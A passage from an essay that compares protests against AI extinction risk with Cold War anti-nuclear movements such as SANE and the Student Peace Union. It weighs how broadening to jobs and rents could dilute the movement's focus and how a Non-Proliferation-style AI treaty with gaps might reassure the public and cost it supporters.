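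The July marchers also complained about rents, lost jobs and damage to the environment. A movement that takes up all of these can attract people who have never worried about extinction, but it may shift its focus to the issues they care about most, as SANE did when it followed its members in turning to the Vietnam War. If AI starts to destroy jobs on a large scale, loss of control could become a low priority for the movement.

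Nobody can test the prediction about relief yet, because the protesters don't have the treaty they want. In May the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed one modelled on the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Boyer noted that the countries likeliest to build a bomb stayed out of that treaty, and that countries with large arsenals kept improving them. The treaty still helped to persuade Americans that the danger was passing. An AI treaty with similar gaps might also reassure people, and Trazzi might lose supporters as the Student Peace Union had by the spring of 1964.
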